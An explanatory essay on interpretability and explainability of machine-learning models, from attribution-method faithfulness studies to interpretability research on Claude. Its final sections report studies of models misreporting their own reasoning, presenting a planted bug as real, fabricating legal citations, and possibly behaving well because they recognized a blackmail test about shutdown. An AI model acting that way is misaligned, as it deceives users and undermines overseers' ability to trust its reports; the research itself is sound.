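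Explanations can also help with interpretable models. Leblanc uses the example of Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look completely different when plotted but have almost the same regression line. Someone who understands the line perfectly still can't tell which dataset it came from. A readable formula also doesn't show which training examples influenced it most, or what would have to change to alter a given prediction significantly.

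Like the physicists, Leblanc links explainability to interpretability, but he thinks a system can be explainable without being interpretable. In his view, people who can't interpret a model explain it less well and have fewer ways to catch mistakes. He offers this as an argument and asks researchers to test the benefits of combining the two properties. He cites one relevant finding, that different measures of feature importance disagree less as the number of features falls.

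### Which part of the dispute experiments can settle

Much of the disagreement about the quadrant for explainable but uninterpretable models is about definitions. The Next Web's *AI models need to be 'interpretable' rather than just 'explainable'* (2020), which summarizes Rudin's paper for general readers, uses "explainable AI" to mean tools for models that don't show clearly how they reach their decisions. By that definition, explainable AI belongs in this quadrant. By the definition Gambhir and colleagues use, a model that nobody can interpret at all can't be there. A bank that runs SHAP on its network, for example, would fit both accounts without changing anything it does.

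Experiments can test whether an explanation matches the model and whether users can use it to predict how changing an input will affect the output. But experiments can't determine how many errors are acceptable, because that depends on how the explanation is used. An explanation that is wrong one time in ten may be good enough for choosing which hypotheses to test in a laboratory, but far too unreliable for telling people why they were denied a loan.

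A common test of faithfulness is to remove the features that a method ranks highest and see how far the predictions move. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) did this with several models that predict how freight travels. Removing the top five features changed the predicted probabilities and sometimes flipped the prediction:

| Features removed | Average change in probability | Predictions flipped |
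|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 percentage points | 22.5% |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 percentage points | 17.8% |
| Five at random | 4.7 percentage points | 5.2% |

Removing the top-ranked features changed every model more than removing random features changed any of them. So both methods found features that the models used, which is good evidence against dismissing post-hoc attributions. But the test can't show how a model combines those features. Removing both switches turns the lamp off whether they are combined by AND or by OR, so the attribution passes equally well either way.

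Faithfulness also varies with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored SHAP and LIME on many models with nearly equal performance, using a rank correlation that is about 0 for random attributions and 1 for perfect agreement. On California house prices, SHAP averaged 0.626 and LIME 0.711. On wine quality, where the eleven chemical features are correlated, the averages were only 0.290 and 0.313. A bank that wanted to rely on either method would therefore need to test it on its own models.

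Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, ran a more demanding test inside GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a network's internal activity as thousands of features, with only a few active at once. They trained a small classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews using 116 of these features, then used SHAP and two other methods to rank the features by their importance to the classifier. Finally, they changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model's odds of producing "wonderful" rather than "awful".

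The three methods agreed with one another fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but agreed much less with the measured effects. SHAP reached 0.279 for the size of a feature's effect, and none of the three did detectably better than chance at identifying its direction, towards "wonderful" or towards "awful". So agreement between two attribution methods doesn't prove that either is faithful.

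Some of the mismatch may come from the study's design. The methods explained the small classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2 itself, and a feature can matter to one but not the other. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore added a test with known answers, using pairs of sentences that differed by one edit. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, the attribution scores identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.520, barely better than guessing.

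## Whether simple models belong among the interpretable ones

Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions assumes that people know which models are interpretable. Almost every list of such models includes linear models and small decision trees. Billa et al. (2026) include both in a benchmark in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, but they cap the depth of ordinary trees so that people can still trace them. They also call interpretability ill-defined and often subjective. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) disputes that simple models are interpretable by definition. It points out that a very simple one-layer neural network is equivalent to a linear regression, so a chart that sorts models by name could place the same function at both the interpretable and the opaque end.

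### Long formulas and short networks

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton argues that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees aren't intrinsically interpretable, because any of them can become too large for a person to follow. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Suppose the bank builds a linear model that gives a weight to each of 10,000 facts about an applicant's spending. A clerk who needs five seconds per multiplication would take about 14 hours to compute one score. A network with the three original inputs and two hidden units needs only eight multiplications, three for each hidden unit and two to combine them, so the clerk would finish in about a minute. If simulatability is the test, the network is more interpretable than the linear model. Lipton admits that what counts as a "reasonable"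 time is subjective, but he thinks human cognition is so limited that people's estimates of it could differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) suggests that a person of normal cognition can simulate a linear regression with at most two variables, or a tree of depth two with four endpoints. The bank's small tree is just within this limit, but the lending formula exceeds it because it has three inputs. The limit seems harsh if the person can use paper, since anyone could do the sum that way, but it makes more sense if they have to hold the whole model in mind at once.

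Lipton also doubts that the parts of a linear model always have a clear meaning. A weight is only as clear as the input it multiplies, and linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which usually take raw or lightly processed data. But people understand the training of a linear model much better, and can prove that it will converge to a unique solution.

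Even with clear inputs, a weight can change its sign when the modeller adds another input. Lipton's example is the association between vaccination and the risk of flu, which may depend on whether the model includes old age. Here are some invented figures for 200 people:

| | Vaccinated | Of these, had flu | Unvaccinated | Of these, had flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 20 | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| Old | 80 | 24 | 20 | 8 |
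| All | 100 | 25 | 100 | 16 |

A linear model that predicts flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a weight of +9 percentage points. Adding age changes the weight to −7.5 points, because vaccinated people had less flu in both age groups. Both models are easy to read, but a reader who took the first weight for the vaccine's effect would conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, accepts that this is a real problem but distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world. We can see exactly what each of the two flu models computes. In the physicists' terms, the first is interpretable, and the problem arises when someone tries to link it to medical knowledge.

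### Four dimensions of difficulty

Räz studies what he calls functional interpretability, which is how well people understand the function a trained model computes over all its inputs. He finds that people understand linear models and trees in different ways.

With a linear model, what a clerk learns from one case applies to every case. If adding a year of work to one applicant's file raises the score by 0.2, she knows that an extra year would do the same for everybody. The bank's tree doesn't allow this inference. Raising our applicant's income from 40,000 to 50,000 doesn't change the decision, but another 1,000 gets her the loan. To understand the tree, the clerk has to look first at how it divides all applicants into groups, then at the decision for each group. The only functions that both kinds of model can represent are constants, such as "refuse everybody", which Räz calls maximally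 interpretable.

In a linear regression with 10,000 weights, what a person learns about a weight from one case still holds for every other case. The person can say what any one weight does, even if they can't work out a score. This may be why Gambhir's slides could list high-dimensional linear regressions as interpretable while Lipton doubts that they are.

Räz identifies four dimensions along which models become harder to understand:

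| Dimension | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | A formula with 3 facts about the applicant | A formula with 10,000 |
| Size of the model | A tree with 4 endpoints | A tree with a million |
| Non-linearity in one input | Each extra year in work adds 0.2 | The value of a year rises and falls over a career |
| Interactions between inputs | A missed payment always costs 0.8 | The cost of a missed payment depends on income and years in work |

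These dimensions don't combine into one score. A tree with three splits is easy to follow even if the bank holds a thousand facts about each applicant, because the reader can ignore the ones the tree never uses. A small tree can also contain interactions among several inputs and remain readable, because the interactions take the form of a series of yes-or-no questions.

Two more general kinds of model pull in opposite directions. A generalized additive model has the form

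f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

where each fᵢ can be almost any smooth curve. People can plot the curves one at a time because the inputs don't interact. Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, allow interactions but build them by multiplying simple functions that are flat up to a point and straight after it, or the reverse. The first kind is easier on interactions and the second on the shape of each part, and Räz sees no principled way to say which is more interpretable overall. When Wetzel and colleagues scored linear regression above decision trees, they must therefore have made some choice about which dimensions matter most.

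Lipton concluded from this kind of variety that interpretability is ill-defined. Räz disagrees and compares interpretability to mathematical proof. Different propositions need different methods of proof, but people can still tell clearly enough whether a given proof works. Similarly, someone can say exactly what they understand about a particular tree or formula, even if no single measure covers both.

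### Conditions on a path that make no difference

People usually explain a tree's decision by listing the conditions along the path that led to it, but some of those conditions can be redundant, like the missed payment of the applicant who earned 20,000. The bank could remove that redundancy by asking about income first. It would refuse everyone earning 30,000 or less, lend to everyone earning above 50,000, and ask about missed payments only for incomes in between.

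Reordering the questions doesn't always help. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who has been bankrupt, has a missed payment or has no job, and lends to everyone else. Its tree asks three questions:

1. Has the applicant been bankrupt? If yes, refuse.
2. Has the applicant missed a payment? If yes, refuse.
3. Does the applicant have a job? If no, refuse. If yes, lend.

An applicant whose only problem is having no job follows a path with three conditions: no bankruptcy, no missed payment, no job. The first two are irrelevant, because the bank would refuse him whatever he answered. If the bank asked about jobs first, his path would be short, but an applicant with a different problem would have the long one.

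Every tree for this rule has this difficulty. The bank must rule out all three problems before lending, so the path to a loan always includes all three questions. An applicant who fails only the last question on that path gets a refusal with two irrelevant conditions attached. With twenty grounds for refusal, some applicant's path would have twenty conditions, nineteen of them irrelevant.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, analyse this redundancy in theory and practice and give several ways to compute explanations without it. They call an explanation "abductive" if it guarantees the output and contains nothing unnecessary. You can find one by dropping a condition from the path and searching the tree for any route that fits the remaining conditions but ends in a different decision. If there is no such route, you leave the condition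 out; otherwise you put it back. You then repeat the test for the next condition. For the applicant without a job, this removes the first two conditions and keeps the third, since dropping "no job" would allow a route that ends in a loan.

The tree therefore contains everything needed to give him a short and correct reason. Reading the path isn't enough to find that reason, but if the tree is small, he could do the search himself.

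### What people do with readable models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether readable models help the people who use them. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. In the first experiment, the model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Everyone who had a model saw the same predicted prices for ordinary apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

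Participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw two weights guessed best, and those who saw eight guessed worst, behind even those who saw none. The researchers hadn't planned to compare eight weights with none, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 new participants. The result supports Lipton's point about size, and a model with eight weights is very small by machine learning standards.

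Seeing the weights also made people worse at catching a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this price less than those who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message that the combination of rooms was unusual, and among them the difference essentially disappeared. It was also absent in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own price before seeing the model.

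These experiments used one kind of model and one task. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared different kinds of model on two tasks. They trained models to predict which Portuguese students would fail, using 1,044 student records, and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, using 21,613 sales. For each dataset they recruited 168 people who worked in education or real estate. Every participant saw one interpretable system, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and one black box, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Some participants also saw SHAP explanations of the random forest.

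Participants predicted a system's output for one student or house and named the feature that most affected its outputs overall. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the interpretable systems and the black boxes on either task, with p-values between 0.087 and 0.296. Participants also rated the interpretable systems as more confusing.

This is weaker evidence for black boxes than it may seem, because everyone saw a summary of how important each feature was, so the forest came with a global explanation. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the systems were equally easy to understand. Bell and colleagues concede that the second task confused some people, who named the most important feature for the individual case.

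The differences between the two interpretable models are more informative. In the housing study, people predicted individual outputs significantly better with the tree than with the linear regression. But when asked which feature was most important, they did worse with the tree than with any other model. Of the 84 people who answered this question for the linear regression, 71 chose the same feature, the house's grade. The 76 who answered it for the tree split mainly among three features, with 30, 24 and 20 votes. Many people who saw a tree picked the feature at the top or one near the end of a branch, even though the instructions stated how important each feature was.

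*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) found a similar advantage for trees on single cases. Participants were better at working out a model's output, and how it would change with the input, for decision trees than for logistic regression or neural networks. They were also better at the second task with logistic regression, which turns a linear formula into a probability, than with neural networks, but the study found no evidence that they were better at the first. Together, the two studies suggest that trees are easier to follow for one case and linear models are easier to summarize, roughly as Räz's analysis would predict.

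### A table with every answer in it

With a look-up table, the gap between single cases and the whole model is as wide as it can be. Suppose the bank runs its network of 50,000 weights on every combination of income from 0 to 200,000 in steps of 1,000, missed payments from 0 to 10, and years in work from 0 to 40. It prints the decisions in a table with

201 × 11 × 41 = 90,651

rows. A clerk can find our applicant's row in a few seconds and read "refuse".

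Gambhir's slides class look-up tables as interpretable but not explainable. For a single applicant, the claim is reasonable, because the clerk knows exactly how the table leads from the applicant's details to the decision, and anyone can repeat the step. But the clerk knows no more about how the bank treats applicants in general than she did when the network made the decisions, so printing those decisions in a table doesn't make them fully interpretable. Large decision trees have the same problem. Räz notes that a tree with no limit on its growth can fit any finite dataset perfectly, and by then it may be little more than a look-up table.

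How well someone can understand the whole table depends on its contents. If the bank had filled it from the lending formula, a patient reader could recover the rule. For any number of missed payments and years in work, the decisions would switch from "refuse" to "lend" at one level of income. That level would rise by 16,000 with each missed payment and fall by 4,000 with each year in work. Most possible tables have no rule like this. There are 2⁹⁰⁶⁵¹ ways to fill the rows with "lend" and "refuse", but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of at most 1,000 binary digits, so almost none of the tables have a description that short.

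The table can help answer the why-question even though the applicant's own row contains no reason for her refusal, because the clerk can search the rows nearby. In a table filled from the lending formula, the row for an income of 44,000 and the row with no missed payment are both marked "lend". So without knowing any rule, the clerk could tell her what would have changed the decision. But neither of them could compare the bank's policy with what bankers know about lending until someone found a pattern in the rows.

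### The same model in front of different readers

The title of Sokol and Flach's paper, *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), suggests that a model's place on the chart depends on who is reading it. Räz's dimensions seem to count against that view, because a formula has the same number of inputs whoever reads it. He also insists that grasping a model isn't purely subjective, since people must be able to teach it to one another and check that they have learned it.

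The two views are partly compatible. An accountant and a teenager may disagree about whether a formula with ten inputs is interpretable, but they would probably agree that it is harder to understand than the same formula with three. The ranking comes from the models themselves, even though readers with different abilities set different cutoffs for what counts as interpretable. This holds only when the models differ along one dimension. The housing study suggests that whether a tree is easier to understand than a linear regression depends on what the reader wants to know.

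Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues go further and argue that people's behaviour, rather than a modeller's intuition, should define what counts as interpretable. Their own study shows why the reader matters. Seeing the model's weights made participants worse at catching its mistake, but the researchers had used the same weights to plan that mistake. They saw that the model overvalued extra bathrooms and chose unusual apartments to exploit this. The researchers had more expertise and time than the participants, and they were looking for a flaw while the participants were estimating a price.

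Even expert readers may want different things from the same explanation. *Explanation for Whom?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same plot of feature attributions and disagree about whether it explains anything. Measures such as faithfulness describe how an explanation relates to the model, but they are little help in judging whether it answers the question someone asked. The paper proposes "hospitality" rather than a separate explanation for each audience. A record of a decision is hospitable when it gives a marked answer to each of several legitimate questions and shows where the answers diverge.

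The man the bank refused because he has no job could use such a record. He wants to know what he would have to change, and the answer is that he needs a job. An auditor may want to know what the bank checked before it refused him, which is all three conditions on his path. Giving the applicant that full path as the reason would mislead him.

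## Where neural networks and language models fall

COMPAS, the court software that Rudin criticizes, is opaque because it is secret. It may not need to be complex, since her three-rule model does just as well. A deep network with published weights is opaque because it is far too complex for a person to take in, even though nothing about it is secret. Commercial language models are usually both secret and complex, so they could be called opaque for either reason.

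### Access, complexity and unpredictability

Gambhir and colleagues class common language models as neither interpretable nor explainable because users don't have access to them. That reason doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, or to the staff of a company that owns a secret model. Gambhir and colleagues rate deep networks slightly higher, as "barely interpretable", because people can inspect all the code but still can't work out in practice what it does. If a company published its language model's weights, the model would therefore move only slightly up the interpretability axis. Gambhir's earlier slides listed proprietary systems and very large models separately under "neither", so he seems to have had both lack of access and complexity in mind.

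The degree of access also varies. Outsiders can enter any prompt into most commercial language models and study the replies, which is enough for attribution methods such as LIME. With an open-weight model, they can also inspect the parameters, but they can't retrain it without the training data.

To show how hard deep networks are to predict, Gambhir and colleagues compare them with a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose numbers look random although a fixed rule produces them. Here is a very small one, which multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16:

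next x = (5x + 3) mod 16

If you start from 7, you get 6, 1, 8, 11. If you start from 8, you get 11, 10, 5, 12. Generators in real use have much larger numbers, so nobody can guess what comes next without doing the arithmetic, but the rule fits on one line and anyone can apply it.

The comparison reveals a tension in the paper's idea of interpretability. One of its tests is whether a person can approximate the model, and a person can't approximate the generator. But the paper also likens interpretability to description length, roughly the length of the shortest program that does the same job, and by that measure the generator is about as interpretable as a model can be. Language models differ from the generator on both counts, since anyone can predict that one will complete "the capital of France is" with "Paris", but nobody has a short description of how it does so.

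| System | Can an outsider inspect the mechanism? | Does anyone have a short description of it? | Can people predict outputs without running it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret one-line lending formula | No | Yes, the bank | Only the bank's staff |
| Proprietary language model | No, only query it | No | Often, for easy prompts |
| Open-weight language model | Yes | No | Often, for easy prompts |
| Number generator with public code | Yes | Yes | No |

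The generator's mechanism is fully known. A network might contain a readable procedure that nobody has found yet, so research alone can change where it falls on the how-question.

### AlphaFold and the history of a protein

Gambhir and colleagues also list AlphaFold under "neither", but in the same sentence they say that its predictions are anchored to biochemical principles. The anchor is a pattern left by evolution. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and two amino acids that are far apart along the chain can end up touching. Suppose positions 20 and 75 touch, and hold together because one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. A mutation that flips one charge makes them repel each other, which may ruin the fold unless a second mutation flips the other charge too. Biologists who compare the same protein in several species might then find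 this (the data are invented):

| Species | Position 20 | Position 75 |
|---|---|---|
| A | positive | negative |
| B | positive | negative |
| C | negative | positive |
| D | negative | positive |

The two positions have changed together, which suggests they are neighbours in the folded protein. With enough pairs like this, you can narrow down the shape, much as you could sketch a map from a list of which towns border each other. AlphaFold's designers built this connection into the network.

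The case for "neither" is that the connection explains what evidence AlphaFold uses, but not how it uses it. Positions can change together without touching. If position 20 touches 75 and 75 touches 130, then 20 and 130 may also be correlated, and the network somehow has to separate direct contacts from indirect ones. A biologist can't learn from the design why the network bent one particular loop to the left.

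AlphaFold could be called explainable because biologists can use the connection to form expectations about the model. For example, it should do worse on a protein with few known relatives, because there is less history to compare. Gambhir and colleagues considered knowing where a model works and fails enough to call an opaque surrogate explainable. They also conjecture, in a footnote, that any model with scientific or predictive value must have something explainable or partly interpretable about it. AlphaFold has plenty of predictive value, so their conjecture implies that this is true of AlphaFold too.

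AlphaFold fits better on their plane with low interpretability and explainability around the middle. People can explain in biological terms why it predicts protein shapes well in general, but they can't yet explain most details of a single shape. The general explanation was unusually easy to find because the designers knew what they had built in. Nobody builds a theory of arithmetic or medicine into a language model, so researchers who want to know how it adds or diagnoses have to look inside it after training.

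### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can describe addition completely in a small enough network. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes tiny transformers trained from scratch to add and subtract almost perfectly, and sets out an algorithm for addition that tracks, among other things, which pairs of digits produce a carry. The paper also reports that only 7% of 180 language models surveyed, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, could add reliably. These much larger models learned arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and may do it differently from the tiny ones. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes MIT research which found that language models encode numbers as points along a helix.

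In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model made by their employer, Anthropic, adds numbers. Individual units in such a network tend to do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a replacement that imitates part of the network using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influence one another and the output. The replacement doesn't copy the original perfectly, so they added correction terms, which they can't interpret.

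A graph like this is a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed or swapped features inside Claude itself and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" leading to a feature for "a sum near 92". The other handled only the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to one for "a sum that ends in 5". Claude answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

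The last-digit feature works like one entry in a memorized addition table, and Claude also uses it in texts that are not about arithmetic. It was active on a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and on a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959, which dates the volume to 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the entry for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, this is good evidence that the feature has the function they attribute to it.

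Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the mechanism in Claude. Attention patterns determine what information moves from one word to another. The method takes these patterns from the original model, so it can't explain how they arise. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

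Another of their cases comes closer to explainability in the physicists' sense. The researchers described to Claude a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude's answer was visual disturbances. In the graph, features for pregnancy and blood pressure activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that wasn't mentioned in the prompt, and these promoted the answer. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis in the graph.

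Here, people interpreted part of a language model and then matched it to what doctors know, the two-step process that Gambhir and colleagues require. However, the symptoms were textbook ones, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that real diagnosis is much more ambiguous.

### Unspoken words in the middle layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, uses an approach that requires fewer resources. The researchers mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main results on two other models. At each layer, a transformer holds a long list of numbers for every position in the text, and later layers read this list and add to it. The researchers wanted to know which words a given list makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

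They first measured how much a small nudge to the list at one layer changes the list at the last layer. A matrix of such effects is called a Jacobian. A single prompt would mix up the model's general tendencies with whatever it happened to be doing at the time, so they averaged the matrix over a thousand prompts. With the average, J, they could translate a list h into words:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

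Here, norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for converting its last layer into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The result ranks the vocabulary, and a person can read the top-ranked words.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions that require one unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

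For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at later layers of Opus 4.5. These are the model's intermediate results, but they don't show how it got 21 from 4 and 17. The tracing from 2025 looks inside one such step, so it explains how the model reaches an answer in more detail than the lens does.

The patterns that the lens can read form what the paper calls the J-space. About 25 of them are active at a typical position, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity. Even so, when the researchers removed the most active patterns throughout the middle layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores for multiple-choice tests, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage hardly changed.

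An experiment with a Spanish text shows the same division. Researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens is therefore little help in understanding how a language model writes the next words of a text, which is its most common task.

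The basic lens also can identify only concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary item, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how the listed concepts relate to one another, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. The researchers also have no way to predict whether a new task will use the J-space.

Most of this evidence comes from a company studying its own proprietary models. Lindsey and colleagues could examine the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a reader who doubts their graph can't. Outsiders can at least test the lens method on other models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced public code and a demonstration on open-weight models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

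### A correct proof and a false report

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers traced the sum again within this longer conversation and found no carrying, only the same two paths as before, one roughly estimating the sum and the other computing its last digit.

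| | What Claude described | What the researchers traced |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 | "Ends in 6" plus "ends in 9" gives "ends in 5" |
| Tens | 3 + 5 + the carried 1 = 9 | A rough estimate of about 92 |
| Order | Ones first, then tens | Both at once |

Claude's reply correctly proves that 36 + 59 is 95, and a pupil could learn from it, but it misdescribes how Claude got every part of the answer except the last digit. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do them through a separate process that gave it different methods.

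Atakishiyev and colleagues would have to call Claude explainable here, at the top of their five-level scale, because it justifies its output and would answer further questions. A bank that used such a model could give every refused applicant a fluent reason and a chance to argue, but nobody could tell from the fluency whether that reason had influenced the refusal.

### Reasoning written before the answer

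A chain of thought could be more trustworthy than an explanation given after the answer, because the model writes it first and can use it to reach the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found one case in which Claude used its written steps this way and two in which it didn't.

In the good case, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. In one bad case, it had to find the cosine of 23,423 without a calculator. It claimed to have done the calculation, but the graph showed no evidence of it. The researchers couldn't rule out a calculation that their method had missed.

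In the other bad case, the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5 next, so it worked backwards, divided 4 by 5, and reported a cosine of 0.8. The correct value is about 0.76, with the angle in radians. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude consistently reached the new one in its chain of thought. By contrast, Claude always got 8 for the square root of 64, whatever the user suggested.

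These cases were hand-picked, so they show that written reasoning can be false, but not how often it is. The cosine problem was also beyond Claude's ability, and a model may be more likely to invent steps when it has no real ones. On problems a model can solve, writing out the steps seems to be part of how it reaches the answer. In the 2026 experiments, removing J-space patterns hurt performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers think the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. This shows that the written steps are useful to the model, but not that they include everything that influenced the answer.

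One experiment measured how honestly a model describes its actions, rather than its reasoning. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the records of 27 software jobs in which an agent had failed to find a bug and had then planted one in the code. They asked the model for a progress summary, as if the work were its own. Its summaries averaged 0.25 on a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). After the researchers trained the model to write ethical reflections when interrupted mid-task, its average on the original, uninterrupted test fell to 0.07. Suppressing the ethics-related patterns that had appeared in its J-space raised the average to 0.22. So people can make a model's reports more honest and can see part of what changed inside it.

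Developers advise caution about chains of thought. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that these chains often misrepresent a model's internal reasoning, and that relying on them in medicine may not be acceptable. In July 2026, Anthropic stated that much of a model's reasoning happens silently. One example is a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, has the chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The model never did so in the ordinary test. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written a word, and when the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. The model may therefore have behaved well partly because it recognized the test, which a reader couldn't have learned from its reply.

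Gambhir and colleagues also call the chain of thought a window into a model's reasoning, but warn that it may not be faithful. They recommend it for catching errors, and it suits that purpose well because a person can correct a wrong step if the model writes it down and then relies on it.

### Can a language model explain itself?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes the more sweeping claim that a language model can't truly explain its own output. When you ask it to, it runs again and predicts another piece of text. A true explanation would have to draw on the training data, parameters or activations behind the original output. Sarkar argues that if the model can't consult these while it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation together doesn't help, because the explanation still isn't grounded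 in the mechanism that produced the answer. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are meant to describe.

The addition case fits this account well, and so does that of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said they were and named databases where he could find them. Sarkar wants chatbots to state that they can't explain their own behaviour and to offer arguments for and against their answers instead. Those arguments can help a user judge an answer, whether or not they reflect how the model produced it.

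Sarkar's contrast with "real" explanations is less convincing. Sarkar counts LIME and SHAP as explanations grounded in the model's mechanism, but LIME is based only on how outputs change with inputs. If a systematic relation to the model's behaviour is enough, a self-explanation that correctly predicted that behaviour should count too. Sarkar mentions a study in which language models' own judgements of which features mattered performed about as well as LIME's.

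The argument also depends on whether a model uses its earlier activity when it writes an explanation. Within one conversation, a transformer's attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so the model has some access to that activity. Researchers can test whether it uses this access, and the best evidence against Sarkar comes from two such tests in the 2026 paper.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, the model answered "rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

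In the other test, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activity and asked what it noticed. They wrote the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected something. With nothing planted, the model's most likely next word was "elephant", and the lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question. When the researchers planted "lightning" there instead, the model named lightning, and the word did not appear anywhere else in its reply. The model also named the planted concept in most trials with other concepts.

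The researchers had chosen these patterns for their effect on the model's words, so changing the patterns would naturally change the words. To control for this, they derived each concept's pattern in another way and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the pattern's variation. Swapping it put the new item among the top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5%. A small, identifiable part of the model's internal state therefore determines what it reports about itself.

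These experiments are enough to reject the claim that self-reports can never reflect a model's internal state, but they don't show that Claude described its addition accurately. They show that a model can name a concept that is active inside it, whereas explaining a sum requires reporting the procedure that produced it. The planted-thought test is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers supplied the claim that a thought had been detected and the model only had to fill in the concept.

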